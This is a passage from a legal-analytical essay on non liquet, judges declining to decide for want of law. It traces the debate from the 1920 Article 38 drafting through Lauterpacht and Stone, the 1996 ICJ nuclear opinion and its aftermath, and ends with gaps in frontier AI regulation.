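The committee's president, Baron Descamps, wanted judges to apply rules recognised by "the legal conscience of civilised nations". The American member, Elihu Root, objected that states would submit to rules they had accepted, but not to principles not yet turned into rules. He had in mind a 1907 plan for an international court on ships captured in war, which let judges fall back on "general principles of justice and equity" and which too few governments ratified. Root preferred that the new court declare a non liquet, a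 refusal to decide because the law gives no answer. According to Wang, he also worried that only some states would accept the court's compulsory jurisdiction, so judges who filled gaps would impose extra obligations on those states alone.

Descamps replied that it would be "absolutely impossible and supremely odious" to make a judge refuse justice when a just solution was available. Most of the committee agreed, and members pointed out that French, Swiss and Dutch law did not allow judges to refuse. Loder, who later dissented in the *Lotus* case, thought the court had a duty to "ripen" customs and principles into positive rules.

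Root then drafted a new text with the British member, Lord Phillimore, under which the court would apply "the general principles of law recognised by civilised nations". Phillimore explained these as principles that all nations accept in their domestic law, such as good faith and the rule that parties may not reopen a matter a court has finally decided. This gave Descamps his additional source and Root some assurance that judges would borrow from existing law instead of consulting their own sense of justice. The committee accepted the wording quickly, and it remains almost unchanged as Article 38(1)(c) of the present Statute.

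The clause gives judges material for filling gaps but does not require them to fill every gap. Wang reports that two members of the committee, Ricci-Busatti and de Lapradelle, pointed out at the time that a further source would not necessarily rule out a non liquet. The principles Phillimore had in mind would not have helped much in 1996, since the principle of good faith does not settle whether a state may use nuclear weapons to survive.

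### Lauterpacht's argument

Hersch Lauterpacht, who joined the International Court of Justice in the 1950s after a long academic career, made the fullest case against non liquet. Scobbie quotes the main passages in *The Theorist as Judge*, and their argument is roughly as follows.

1. The law's main task is to keep the peace, by giving states a way of settling disputes without force.
2. If a court may turn down a claim because it finds no law on the matter, the law has abandoned that task and left the dispute to force.
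3. A legal system must therefore be complete, in the sense that a court can dispose of every claim, even though individual treaties and customs have gaps.
4. Judges have the means to do this. They can turn to general principles when treaties and custom run out, and if even these don't help, they can reject the claim because no rule supports it.
5. A court that has jurisdiction therefore may not refuse to decide because the law is missing, disputed or unclear.

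In 1933 Lauterpacht treated completeness as something every legal system has to assume. He later added evidence from legal practice, claiming that no international tribunal had ever declared a non liquet, although the poor state of international law had often tempted them to. He took this as proof that the law already prohibited non liquet.

Lauterpacht knew that if courts simply reject any claim that no rule supports, the law is complete only in a rather empty sense. He wanted judges to look at the purpose of the law as a whole when the existing rules gave an unsatisfactory result. In his view, identifying such a gap already partly suggests how to fill it. He accepted that judges make law when they fill these gaps, but within limits. They should lay down a broad principle, apply it to the case and leave established rights alone. If the law was clear but unjust, they should apply it and then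 make a non-binding recommendation that the winner give up some of what it had won.

The second premise is the most doubtful. States that fail to get an answer from a court can still negotiate, as Australia and Japan did in the 1950s in their dispute over Japanese pearl fishing on Australia's continental shelf. According to Scobbie, the legal scholar Julius Stone reportedly advised the Australian government to request a non liquet if Japan relied before the Court on the freedom of the high seas or on *Lotus*. The Court never ruled, because the two governments agreed on a provisional arrangement for the pearlers. The philosopher Ilmar Tammelo argued that a non liquet would have produced the same result. But the dispute was not a matter of life and death, and Lauterpacht's premise is more plausible for states that fear each other.

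### Stone's reply

In his 1959 reply, Stone argued first from logic. A closing rule would exclude a non liquet, and so would a rule that forbids judges to refuse a case, but logic does not guarantee that a particular legal system has either one. Anyone who thinks international law forbids non liquet must therefore find the ban in its sources rather than derive it from the idea of law.

He then argued that the sources contained no rule against non liquet. He conceded that hardly any state had asked for one and hardly any tribunal had declared one, but he thought there were other explanations. The lawyers who argue and decide these cases trained in national systems that strongly oppose non liquet, and a state that asks for one comes close to confessing that the law doesn't support its claim. He also thought that national bans proved nothing about international courts, because their powers are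 so different. He said that general principles do not compel a court to reach one result. Several principles may be available, and a judge who picks one is making law.

Stone and Lauterpacht both distrusted the permissive *Lotus* presumption, and Stone thought a prohibitive closing rule unworkable. Without either rule, a ban on non liquet could only mean that international judges have the power to create law. Stone concluded that there was no ban, because no international legislature existed to grant judges that power or, as he stressed, to correct their mistakes.

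Prosper Weil, a French international lawyer writing after the 1996 opinion, argued that a court does not legislate when it fills a gap. As Quane reports, he held that extending existing principles to a new case only develops the law, which is part of any judge's job. Quane adds that the states in Lauterpacht's examples had agreed to let a court settle their dispute, so a court that does so is carrying out its mandate. This is a fair answer where both states consented to the case, but it is less persuasive when the court's reasoning will affect states that did not consent.

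Scobbie objects that Stone reasons about rules one at a time. Scobbie is free to drink whisky, for example, but in some Scottish cities he may not do so in a park, and nobody can work out his legal position from either statement alone. He argues that many apparent gaps disappear once judges have read all the rules and principles together. The *Lotus* presumption then means only that nothing in the whole system forbids the act.

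This is good advice to judges, but reading the rules together does not always produce an answer. Fleischhauer read self-defence and humanitarian law together in 1996 and found two principles of equal rank, with no rule for choosing between them. Stone also seems right that the ban on refusing to decide needs a source. The long practice of tribunals is the best candidate, but as with the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945, avoiding something for decades does not necessarily show a belief that the law forbids it.

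### Accidental and deliberate gaps

Lauterpacht and Stone paid little attention to why the law was silent, but the French scholar Lucien Siorat did, and his 1958 book distinguished five kinds of deficiency in the law, which Quane sets out from Stone's account. In the first three, a text is obscure, bears only indirectly on the case, or gives a clear answer that the parties find unsatisfactory. The other two are true silences. A *lacune* is accidental, because states did not foresee the problem. An *insuffisance sociale* is deliberate, and only a friendly settlement between the states concerned can resolve it. Siorat held that a court must declare a non liquet when the silence is deliberate. Wang notes that he thought judges could use general principles to fill accidental gaps.

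The absence of a ban on nuclear weapons seems deliberate, because states had known about the weapons for fifty years and could not agree on one. But the same states accepted that humanitarian law applied to them, so they had not left nuclear weapons entirely unregulated. Siorat's distinction supports the judges' refusal to invent a treaty-like prohibition, but is less helpful in deciding whether they should have applied the general rules until they reached an answer.

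Siorat was concerned with states, but his distinction can be extended to statutes. If the legislators who wrote an AI law had discussed a national emergency and chosen not to provide for it, a judge would have little reason to treat the silence as an oversight. If they had never thought of it, the judge could more easily ask what they would have wanted. A judge bound by a rule like the French one would have to decide the case in both situations.

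The 1996 opinion revived the debate. Weil accepted that the Court had made a genuine non liquet. Quane lists Mariano Aznar-Gómez among the writers who think a court may do this. His position is closer to Stone's than to Siorat's, because he treats the declaration as permitted rather than required. Quane similarly argues that a court must be free to report that no relevant law exists, because deciding whether any does is part of its job.

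Daniel Bodansky distinguished two kinds of non liquet ("it is not clear"). In the terms Wang takes from him, a non liquet is ontological if the law has no rule on the question, and epistemological if a rule exists but the judges cannot make it out. Better arguments in a later case may reveal an obscure rule, but if there is no rule, only new law will help. The Court's statement that it "cannot conclude definitively" fits either kind.

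Jörg Kammerhofer denied that the law's silence can be a gap. He argued that a legal order consists only of its norms, so a court can say that an unregulated act, such as sharpening a pencil, breaks no rule. Quane lists Kammerhofer and Bodansky among the writers who do not regard the 1996 opinion as a non liquet.

Kammerhofer's argument works well when doubt comes from the absence of norms, as with pencil-sharpening. It works much less well for nuclear self-defence, because the most likely reading of the 1996 opinion is that the judges saw conflicting norms.

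### Does the ban cover advisory opinions?

All the written versions of the ban on refusing to decide concern disputes. The Institut and the International Law Commission were drafting rules for arbitration, and Article 38 describes the Court's function as deciding "such disputes as are submitted to it", which Pellet and Müller call only a partial definition of what the Court does. Lauterpacht's fallback of rejecting the claim also requires someone to have made a claim.

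Lauterpacht thought that the ban on refusing to decide also covered advisory opinions, because every request for one could be restated as a claim. Quane doubts that the Court would be willing to restate requests this way. Doing so would also make the outcome depend on who is treated as the claimant, even though the law is the same. If the General Assembly had claimed that using nuclear weapons to save a state is unlawful, and the claim had failed because no rule existed, the use would be allowed. If a nuclear power had instead claimed a right to use them for that purpose, and its claim had failed for the same reason, the use would be forbidden.

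Shahabuddeen made a better argument for treating advisory and contentious proceedings alike, which is that the Court applies the same law in both. But the rule against non liquet concerns what a judge must do with the law, and the reasons for it are stronger when two parties need their dispute settled than when the General Assembly asks for advice, since the Assembly could carry on without an answer and did.

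The Court had given an incomplete advisory opinion once before. In 1949, after the murder of a UN mediator in Jerusalem, it advised that both the United Nations and the victim's own country could claim compensation for harm to UN staff, but it found no rule that gave either claim priority. The Dutch scholar J. H. W. Verzijl counted this as a non liquet. Scobbie thinks the judges may just have been declining to rule on a hypothetical conflict. They did add the safeguard that the state responsible would not have to pay twice. The 1996 opinion has no comparable protection for the case it left open, apart from the general requirements in the rest of paragraph 105.

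Scobbie also finds it odd that President Bedjaoui used his casting vote in 1996 to carry a paragraph that declined to decide. The casting vote exists partly so that a tie cannot stop the Court from deciding.

The ban on refusing to decide seems fairly secure for judgments and arbitral awards, at least as settled practice. For advisory opinions, it rests on little more than Lauterpacht's authority and the general expectation that courts answer questions.

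### What tribunals borrowed

Judges who fill a gap in the law need a basis for their answer, such as general principles. In 1898, during the war with Spain, the US Navy cut a British company's telegraph cables at Manila. In the arbitration that followed between Britain and the United States, the British government admitted that no treaty or rule required compensation, and asked the tribunal to lay down a rule that did. Morita reports that the arbitrators replied that lawyers can solve such cases by working out the corollaries of general principles, "exactly as in the mathematical sciences". They took their principles from the law of naval warfare and ruled against the company.

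The Trail Smelter arbitrators gave two reasons for borrowing from US Supreme Court decisions, rather than assuming that domestic law transfers automatically. No international rule conflicted with the decisions, and nothing peculiar to the US Constitution made them unsuitable.

The Corfu Channel case began in 1946, when British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and forty-four sailors died. A 1907 convention required states to warn of minefields, but only in wartime. The Court did not extend the convention to peacetime, but it did apply the moral reason behind it. It held that Albania should have warned the ships because of "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war". It also relied on freedom of navigation and on every state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm other states.

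In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands asked the Court which rules governed the division of the seabed between them. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted a line equally distant from each coast. Germany had not joined the treaty containing that method, and the Court found that customary law did not require it either. None of the three states was a defendant who could win by default. The Court turned to equity, or fairness, which it treated as part of the law of the continental shelf and not as "abstract justice", and told the three governments to negotiate on that basis. Vice-President Koretsky, dissenting, thought equity so vague that it would let in subjective and sometimes arbitrary judgments. According to Scobbie, Stone later called the case a disguised non liquet, meaning a refusal to decide because the law gives no clear answer.

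Stone's description is a little unfair, because the Court told the parties what to take into account, and they did reach agreement. It better fits a later ruling, from 1997, which left Hungary and Slovakia to agree on the future of a system of dams on the Danube. Slovakia asked for another judgment the following year, and twenty years after the original ruling there was still no agreement. Morita suggests that this might count as a non liquet in effect, even if the Court didn't call it one.

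Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, another judge of the Court, also suspected that tribunals sometimes conceal a refusal to decide. In his view, a court that dismisses a claim because no rule covers it has in substance declared a non liquet. If so, Lauterpacht's fallback would achieve much less. Fitzmaurice concluded that anyone who wants to avoid such outcomes must accept some lawmaking by judges.

It is also hard to predict what judges will borrow. In 1949 the Court treated humanity as a sufficient basis for a legal duty, but in the South West Africa case of 1966 it held that humanitarian considerations are not in themselves rules of law. A government or company trying to learn its legal position before acting would have found these two cases difficult to reconcile.

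### Kosovo and climate change

The Court has not repeated its 1996 refusal to decide. In 2010 it avoided another refusal by answering a narrow question. The General Assembly had asked whether Kosovo's declaration of independence was "in accordance with international law". The Court treated this as asking only whether international law prohibited the declaration. It found no prohibition and held, by ten votes to four, that the declaration had not violated international law. It declined to say whether Kosovo had any positive right to become independent.

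Judge Simma criticised this as a straightforward application of *Lotus*, "redolent of nineteenth-century positivism". He thought the Court should have considered whether international law was deliberately neutral on the matter. An act that breaks no rule may be merely tolerated, permissible, or even desirable, and the majority's method did not allow for these distinctions. Morita replies that they belong to the law as people would like it to be, and cannot make an unprohibited act prohibited. That is true, but Simma wanted the Court to say more about what the absence of a prohibition meant.

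Quane observes that none of the states that took part asked for a non liquet, and that the Court's method leaves almost no room for one. If the law's silence always means that an act accords with the law, judges never have to say that the law gives no answer. But this method would not have settled the nuclear case, where the Court found no specific prohibition and still had to apply humanitarian law.

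The International Court of Justice took the opposite approach in *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), its opinion on what states must do to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions. The Court rejected several governments' argument that the climate treaties were the only law on the subject. It held unanimously that states also have a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment by acting with due diligence, which means taking the care one can reasonably expect of a state in its position. It called this standard stringent and said that its requirements vary with the risk and with each state's capabilities.

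The duty comes from Trail Smelter and Corfu Channel. The judges could apply it as a standard of conduct without setting an emissions limit for each country or deciding in the abstract who had broken the law. They left breach and causation to be decided in particular cases. The Court could have given a similar conditional answer in 1996, when it had already recognised that states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other countries.

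The climate case was easier in one respect. Rising seas threaten the survival of some island states, and that was a reason to enforce the general duty, whereas in the nuclear case a state's survival was the proposed reason for setting the general rules aside.

### Hard security cases in national courts

The Tokyo District Court ruled on nuclear weapons in 1963, long before the International Court's 1996 opinion. Survivors of the Hiroshima bombing had sued the Japanese government for compensation, and the government argued that no rule covered a completely new weapon. The court rejected that argument, as Morita recounts. It held that the law also contains prohibitions that judges reach by interpretation and analogy, and it found the bombing illegal but awarded no compensation. The judges had a great advantage over the International Court because they knew which weapon had been used on which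 city and what it had done.

Most national judges who face a difficult security case do not declare a gap in the law. American courts can instead dismiss a case as a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the President. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962) the US Supreme Court listed the signs of such a question, including a lack of "judicially discoverable and manageable standards" for answering it. In 2010 a federal appeals court used the doctrine to dismiss a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that American cruise missiles had destroyed in 1998. The owners said the government had wrongly linked them to terrorism.

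A court that dismisses a case this way declines to take the question, which differs from a non liquet, a finding that the law provides no answer. The distinction was of little use to the factory's owners, because the government had already acted and its decision stood.

Canada's Supreme Court handled a similar problem differently. In *Operation Dismantle v. The Queen* (1985), a coalition of peace groups argued that letting the United States test cruise missiles in Canada raised the risk of nuclear war and so violated Canadians' right to life. The judges held that they could review cabinet decisions on defence, but they threw out the claim because nobody could prove how foreign governments would react to the tests. Under any law on catastrophic risk, a court that insists on proof will tend to rule against whichever side has to predict the future, so the outcome may depend on who must prove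 what.

Criminal courts read penal laws strictly, so if a statute does not clearly cover what the defendant did, he goes free. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the defendant had sent a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma. A federal law punished anyone who took a stolen motor vehicle across state lines, and defined the term to include any "self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". Justice Holmes wrote that those words called up a picture of something that moves on land. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, although Congress might well have included aeroplanes if it had thought of them.

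A company that trained or released a dangerous AI model in a way its country's penal statute did not mention could expect a court to read the statute strictly, in the company's favour. Strict reading would not help much if the statute clearly banned the training run but lacked an exception for emergencies, and the company would then need a defence.

Judges may also decide a case but give great weight to the government's view of the danger. A current dispute over AI shows how much this deference can matter. The Pentagon designated Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a US federal appeals court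 upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

In August a federal court in California had ruled the other way on a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Both courts asked ordinary legal questions about officials' powers and their reasons for using them. Neither declared that the law had no answer, even though Congress can hardly have had this sort of dispute in mind. The Californian ruling also shows that a claim of national security does not always stop a court from examining the government's actions. But the two courts reached different results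 on closely related decisions, and the company found out what the law required only after the government had acted. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the September ruling still stood.

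## What happened to the open nuclear question after 1996?

Judges Shahabuddeen and Koroma feared that governments would take the Court's refusal to decide as permission to judge for themselves. Judge Vereshchetin hoped that states would fill the gap by treaty. Or the Court's wording may have made no difference to how the nuclear powers behaved. Thirty years of military doctrine, treaty-making and litigation offer some evidence on each view. But no state has used a nuclear weapon in that time, so no government has had to defend a claim that its survival justified using one.

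### Nuclear doctrines

In April 1995, while the case was pending, the United States, Britain, France and Russia each promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement meant to stop the weapons from spreading. Each made an exception for "an invasion or any other attack" by such a state acting with a nuclear-armed ally, whether or not the attack threatened anyone's survival. The nuclear powers also claimed a more general right, which the Court described as self-defence against attacks on their "vital security interests". France had used similar language in its 1994 defence white paper.

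Their later wording is different.

| State | Document | When it would consider using nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | In "extreme circumstances to defend the vital interests" of the country, its allies and partners |
| United Kingdom | Government statement, 2026 | In "extreme circumstances of self-defence", including the defence of NATO allies |
| France | Defence white paper, 2013 | In "extreme circumstances of self-defence" (translated) |
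| Russia | Presidential order, 2024 | After a nuclear or other mass-destruction attack, or a conventional attack that creates "a critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus |

The British and French phrases are almost identical to the Court's in paragraph 2E, "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", but they omit the condition that followed it, that a state's very survival must be at stake. The UK government (2026) also includes allies, which fits Judge Fleischhauer's broad reading of "a State". The American formula, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review Fact Sheet* (2022), is looser still, because a country can have vital interests abroad that have little to do with its survival. The Federation of American Scientists' *The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review* traces the words "extreme circumstances" to the previous Democratic administration's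 2010 review.

The British and French wording looks borrowed from the Court's opinion, but the idea behind it is older. NATO leaders had already called nuclear forces "weapons of last resort" in 1990, so these governments did not necessarily take the Court's exception and drop its limit.

A British white paper of 2006 on replacing the Trident missile submarines provides better evidence. In it, the government cited the opinion as confirming that the laws of armed conflict apply to nuclear weapons and as rejecting the argument that using them would necessarily be unlawful. Both points are accurate, but the summary left out the Court's finding that nuclear use would "generally" break those laws. Britain had already argued in 1995 that some uses could be lawful, so the opinion gave it legal support for a view it already held.

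The other doctrines rely on the opinion less, if at all. The blog post *The United States has published its Nuclear Declaratory Policy* (2022) reproduces the legal passage of the 2022 American review. That passage cites the Pentagon's Law of War Manual for the rule that the law of war governs nuclear weapons, and does not mention the Court. The French formula refers to self-defence, also without naming the Court. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) lists the "generally recognized principles and norms of international law" among its legal bases but does not mention the opinion.

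Russia's declared threshold for using nuclear weapons has fallen, risen and fallen again since 1996. In December 1997, its national security concept reserved them for threats to the country's "very existence", which is close to the Court's phrase. The military doctrine of 2000 lowered the threshold to large-scale conventional attacks in situations "critical to the national security" of Russia. According to *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* (Kacprzyk, 2024), the test for a conventional attack from 2010 was again a threat to "the very existence" of the state. In November 2024, during the war in Ukraine, Vladimir Putin replaced that test with the "critical threat" in the table and extended it to Belarus. The Court's opinion did not change during this period, so it cannot explain these shifts.

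The 2024 document contains a self-judging exception, because the President alone decides when it applies. One of its stated principles is that an adversary should be uncertain about the scale, time and place of nuclear use. Savenko (2026), in *Russia Has Widened the Conditions of Its Nuclear Doctrine*, points out that the published text gives no measure of when a threat becomes critical, such as the number of incidents or the amount of damage. A government can still claim a wide right and choose not to use it. Ukrainian troops had entered Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, but Putin said the following May that there had been no need for nuclear weapons.

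Britain also keeps what it calls "deliberate ambiguity" about when, how and on what scale it would use nuclear weapons. These governments want their enemies to be unsure what they will do, and would probably want this even if the law were clear. Legal uncertainty helps them in a different way, because critics cannot point to a ruling that the policy is illegal.

The United States has not published a formal posture review since 2022. The Pentagon is instead conducting a less formal "nuclear strategy review" (Arms Control Association, *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, 2026). Officials previewed it in August and plan to add limited options for nuclear war while leaving the declared policy unchanged (Arms Control Association, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, 2026). Elbridge Colby, who leads the review, wants options a president might credibly use, because the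 existing ones could cause a catastrophe "way out of proportion" to the dispute. On 24 November two Democratic senators asked the defence secretary to drop the plans, arguing that leaders may see lower-yield weapons as more "usable" (Wilkins, *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons*, 2026).

Colby says he wants limited options that stand a chance of "favorably managing escalation", and escalation was one of the Court's doubts about limited use in 1996. His reasons are military, and he has not presented the plan as an answer to the Court. But the plan shows that a state can move further into the area the Court left uncertain without changing the wording of its official policy.

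### From the duty to negotiate to a ban

In operative paragraph 2F the judges agreed unanimously that states must "pursue in good faith and bring to a conclusion" negotiations on nuclear disarmament. Article VI of the NPT already required its members to negotiate in good faith, and the Court read this as a duty to achieve disarmament itself. In paragraph 98 it connected this duty to the uncertainty in the law, warning that international law was "bound to suffer" from continued disagreement about nuclear weapons and recommending complete disarmament as the way to end that disagreement.

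Starting in December 1996, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution every year calling for talks on a convention to eliminate nuclear weapons, but no such talks began for two decades. The Peace and Health Blog's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion* (2026), a retrospective from the physicians' campaign IPPNW, blames this partly on lawyers, who argued over the one point that divided the judges and largely overlooked the points on which they all agreed.

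Interest revived in 2013 and 2014, when Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. At the last conference, in Vienna, Austria pledged to help "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons". More than 120 states endorsed the pledge. The General Assembly set up a working group, which voted on 19 August 2016 to recommend negotiating a ban. The Assembly agreed later that year, and 122 states voted on 7 July 2017 to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force on 22 January 2021.

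The "legal gap" in these debates was larger than the one in 2E. As the Peace and Health Blog explains, campaigners were thinking more about unfinished disarmament than about when a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons. They wanted a general ban, which the Court had said in 2B did not exist. Their case for a treaty would have been almost the same if the judges had left out their doubts about extreme self-defence.

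Several allies of the United States denied that there was a gap. The HuffPost's *Nukes, Gaps, and International Law* (2016) describes Canada's argument that the mere absence of a legal norm does not make a gap, and that using and possessing nuclear weapons was not illegal under customary law. The Netherlands quoted the Court's 1986 judgment that general international law sets no limit on a state's armaments. The article replies that anyone who denies the gap assumes that the law implicitly permits what it does not prohibit. This is the permissive closing rule, which the Court had chosen not to rely on.

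The treaty's members promise "never under any circumstances" to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to develop, test, produce, possess or stockpile them. The preamble repeats the duty in 2F of the Court's opinion nearly word for word. It also adapts the first half of 2E. The Court wrote that nuclear use would "generally" be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but the drafters wrote that "any use" would be, and they left out the exception for a state's survival.

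A version of the survival claim remains in the withdrawal clause, which is more precise than the Court's answer. A member may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests", but it must give twelve months' notice, and if it is at war when that period ends, it stays bound until the war ends. The member still judges its own emergency, but it cannot use that judgement to escape the ban in the middle of a crisis.

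The nuclear weapons ban treaty has 75 members and another 26 signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states have stayed out: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The countries that rely on American nuclear protection have also stayed out. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists these as the other NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia.

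The members of the nuclear ban treaty held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. In their joint declaration, they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called on every other state to join (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). They also agreed on a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026).

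A treaty binds only its members unless its rules also become custom. Many supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons think it is contributing to a customary ban and helping to close the gap in the law. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg (2021) disagree in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, and expect the treaty to have limited influence on the Court until nuclear powers start to join. Membership has grown from 52 to 75 since they wrote, but none of the new members has nuclear weapons. Some states still rely on nuclear deterrence, which was the main obstacle to a customary ban in 1996.

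### Human rights and the Marshall Islands

In 2018, the UN Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the main treaty on civil and political rights, reached a firmer conclusion than the Court. In General Comment 36, its guidance on the right to life, the Committee found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons is "incompatible with respect for the right to life" and "may amount to a ...". The passage, which *30 Years of the Nuclear Weapons Advisory Opinion* (Škiljan, 2026) quotes, makes no exception for a state whose survival is at stake.

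In 1996 the Court considered the right to life but held that in wartime the law of armed conflict decides whether a killing is arbitrary, so human rights law could not settle what that law left open. The Court has since treated the two bodies of law as complementary. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg generally doubt that a new opinion would differ much, but they think the right to life would now strongly influence the judges. However, the Committee's comments do not bind states, and the 1996 opinion probably did not prompt this one, because the Committee had already written in 1984 that states should prohibit nuclear weapons and recognise their use as a crime against humanity.

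Škiljan also describes a development that did come from the opinion. The Court had called the basic rules of humanitarian law "intransgressible". In 2001 the International Law Commission cited that word when it suggested that these rules were peremptory, meaning that states may not depart from them even by agreement. In 2022 the Commission put them on its list of peremptory norms. The list, which is not exhaustive, does not include the right of self-defence. If the Commission is right, Fleischhauer's view that self-defence and humanitarian law have equal rank is much harder to defend, and a threat to a state's survival could not excuse an attack on civilians. The Court was also unsure whether using a small nuclear weapon far from civilians would break those rules, and that question would remain open.

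In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, tried to have the Court enforce the duty to negotiate disarmament in 2F. It filed cases against all nine nuclear-armed states, but only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. Britain was bound by the NPT, but India and Pakistan had never joined it, so the claims against them depended on the duty to negotiate also being customary law.

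On 5 October 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases without reaching that question. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed, because the country's earlier public statements had been too general for the three governments to know that it opposed their own conduct. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the President's casting vote decided the outcome. Mohammed Bedjaoui, whose casting vote had carried 2E twenty years earlier, sat as the judge chosen by the Marshall Islands and dissented.

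The judges declined jurisdiction without saying that the law was unclear. But no court has applied the unanimous duty in 2F to a nuclear power, and nobody knows whether that duty binds states outside the NPT. The Marshall Islands also sued the United States in an American court, and a federal appeals court dismissed the suit in 2017, partly because it raised a political question.

### Would a clear ruling have changed anything?

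Most commentators who marked the opinion's thirtieth anniversary in July 2026 supported disarmament, and their assessments were fairly gloomy. The Peace and Health Blog credits the opinion with starting the process that led to the ban treaty, but concludes that elimination "seems farther away than ever". Jana Baldus, in the European Leadership Network's *Thirty years later, the ICJ’s advisory opinion on nuclear weapons still matters* (2026), thinks the opinion's main achievement was establishing that international law applies to nuclear weapons and that disarmament is a legal duty. But she finds governments more attached to deterrence than before, and doubts that legal arguments alone will change that. She points to Putin's threats during the war in Ukraine and to Donald Trump's recent remarks during the war in Iran.

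The state of arms control supports this pessimism. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The NPT's members have failed to agree on an outcome at three review conferences in a row. The world still has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. There were several times as many in 1996, but the United States and Russia had begun cutting their arsenals before the opinion, and the end of the Cold War is a much more obvious cause of the decline.

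Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg suggest another reason to think the Court's refusal mattered little. They think it "by no means certain" that the Court would reach a radically different conclusion if asked the same question again. They expect judges to find limited nuclear strikes unlawful in most if not all circumstances because of the risk of escalation. But they think judges would still find no customary ban, despite the further decades without nuclear use.

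Nobody can observe what would have happened if the Court had declared every use of nuclear weapons illegal, but the opinion allows a rough comparison. The judges agreed on a clear duty to negotiate disarmament in 2F, while 2E left them doubtful and divided. The nuclear powers did not disarm in response to 2F, and none of them took part when 122 states tried to carry out the duty by negotiating a ban. This suggests that a clear ruling on use would not have led them to give up their weapons either, especially since advisory opinions are not binding.

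The comparison is imperfect, though, because a state can blame others when negotiations fail, but it alone decides whether to launch a weapon or issue a threat. A clear prohibition might also have had a gradual effect through military lawyers, national courts or the voters of allied countries. At the least, the British government could not have cited the opinion in 2006 to support its position.

Vereshchetin hoped that honestly admitting a gap in the law would lead states to fill it, and the ban treaty gives that hope some support. But states can also make new law after a court has given a definite answer, as they did when they reversed the *Lotus* judgment by treaty. An opinion that openly permitted nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence, as Judge Guillaume wanted, might have provoked a similar reaction. The maritime states could agree on a new rule partly because any of them might one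 day have an officer on trial abroad, but the nuclear powers have no comparable reason to want a ban that their rivals might break.

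## Which extreme cases do frontier AI laws leave open now?

AI law has few rules as strict as those that states accepted as binding in the nuclear case. In December 2026, no law in force in the European Union, the United States or China bans companies outright from training a model above a set level of capability. AI laws in these places mostly require companies to assess risks, publish plans and report accidents, and some let officials restrict a finished model. A government that wanted a dangerous training run would therefore rarely need an exception to an AI statute. It might need one to release a model that officials had ordered off the market, or to overcome limits that a company had set for itself.

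The table sorts the main measures by how they treat a dangerous training run, a dangerous release, and a claim that either is necessary in a national emergency. "Silence" means the measure has no provision for the case. The outcome then depends on the closing rule of the wider legal system, which usually allows private companies to do what the law does not prohibit.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Dangerous training run | Dangerous release | Claimed national emergency |
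|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; the Commission can enforce its rules on models since August 2026 | Duties to reduce risk, but no ban | Delegated discretion: the Commission may restrict or withdraw the model | Exclusion for defence and national security |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Prohibition if the company finds the risk unacceptable | The same prohibition | Silence |
| Council of Europe convention | Open for signature since 2024 | Mostly excluded as research | General duties on states | Exclusion |
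| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Silence, apart from the company's own framework | Silence, apart from the company's own framework | Exclusion for lawful federal activity, otherwise silence |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Silence | Silence | Silence |
| China's generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | Exclusion if the developer offers no public service | Delegated discretion for many public services | Silence |
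| US pre-release framework | Voluntary and unpublished | Silence | Delegated discretion in practice | Silence |
| US export controls | In force | Silence on training at home by Americans | Delegated discretion over foreign access | Delegated discretion |
| Company frameworks | Voluntary, but partly enforceable in California | Prohibition, with exceptions the company judges | The same | Usually silence |

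### The European exclusions

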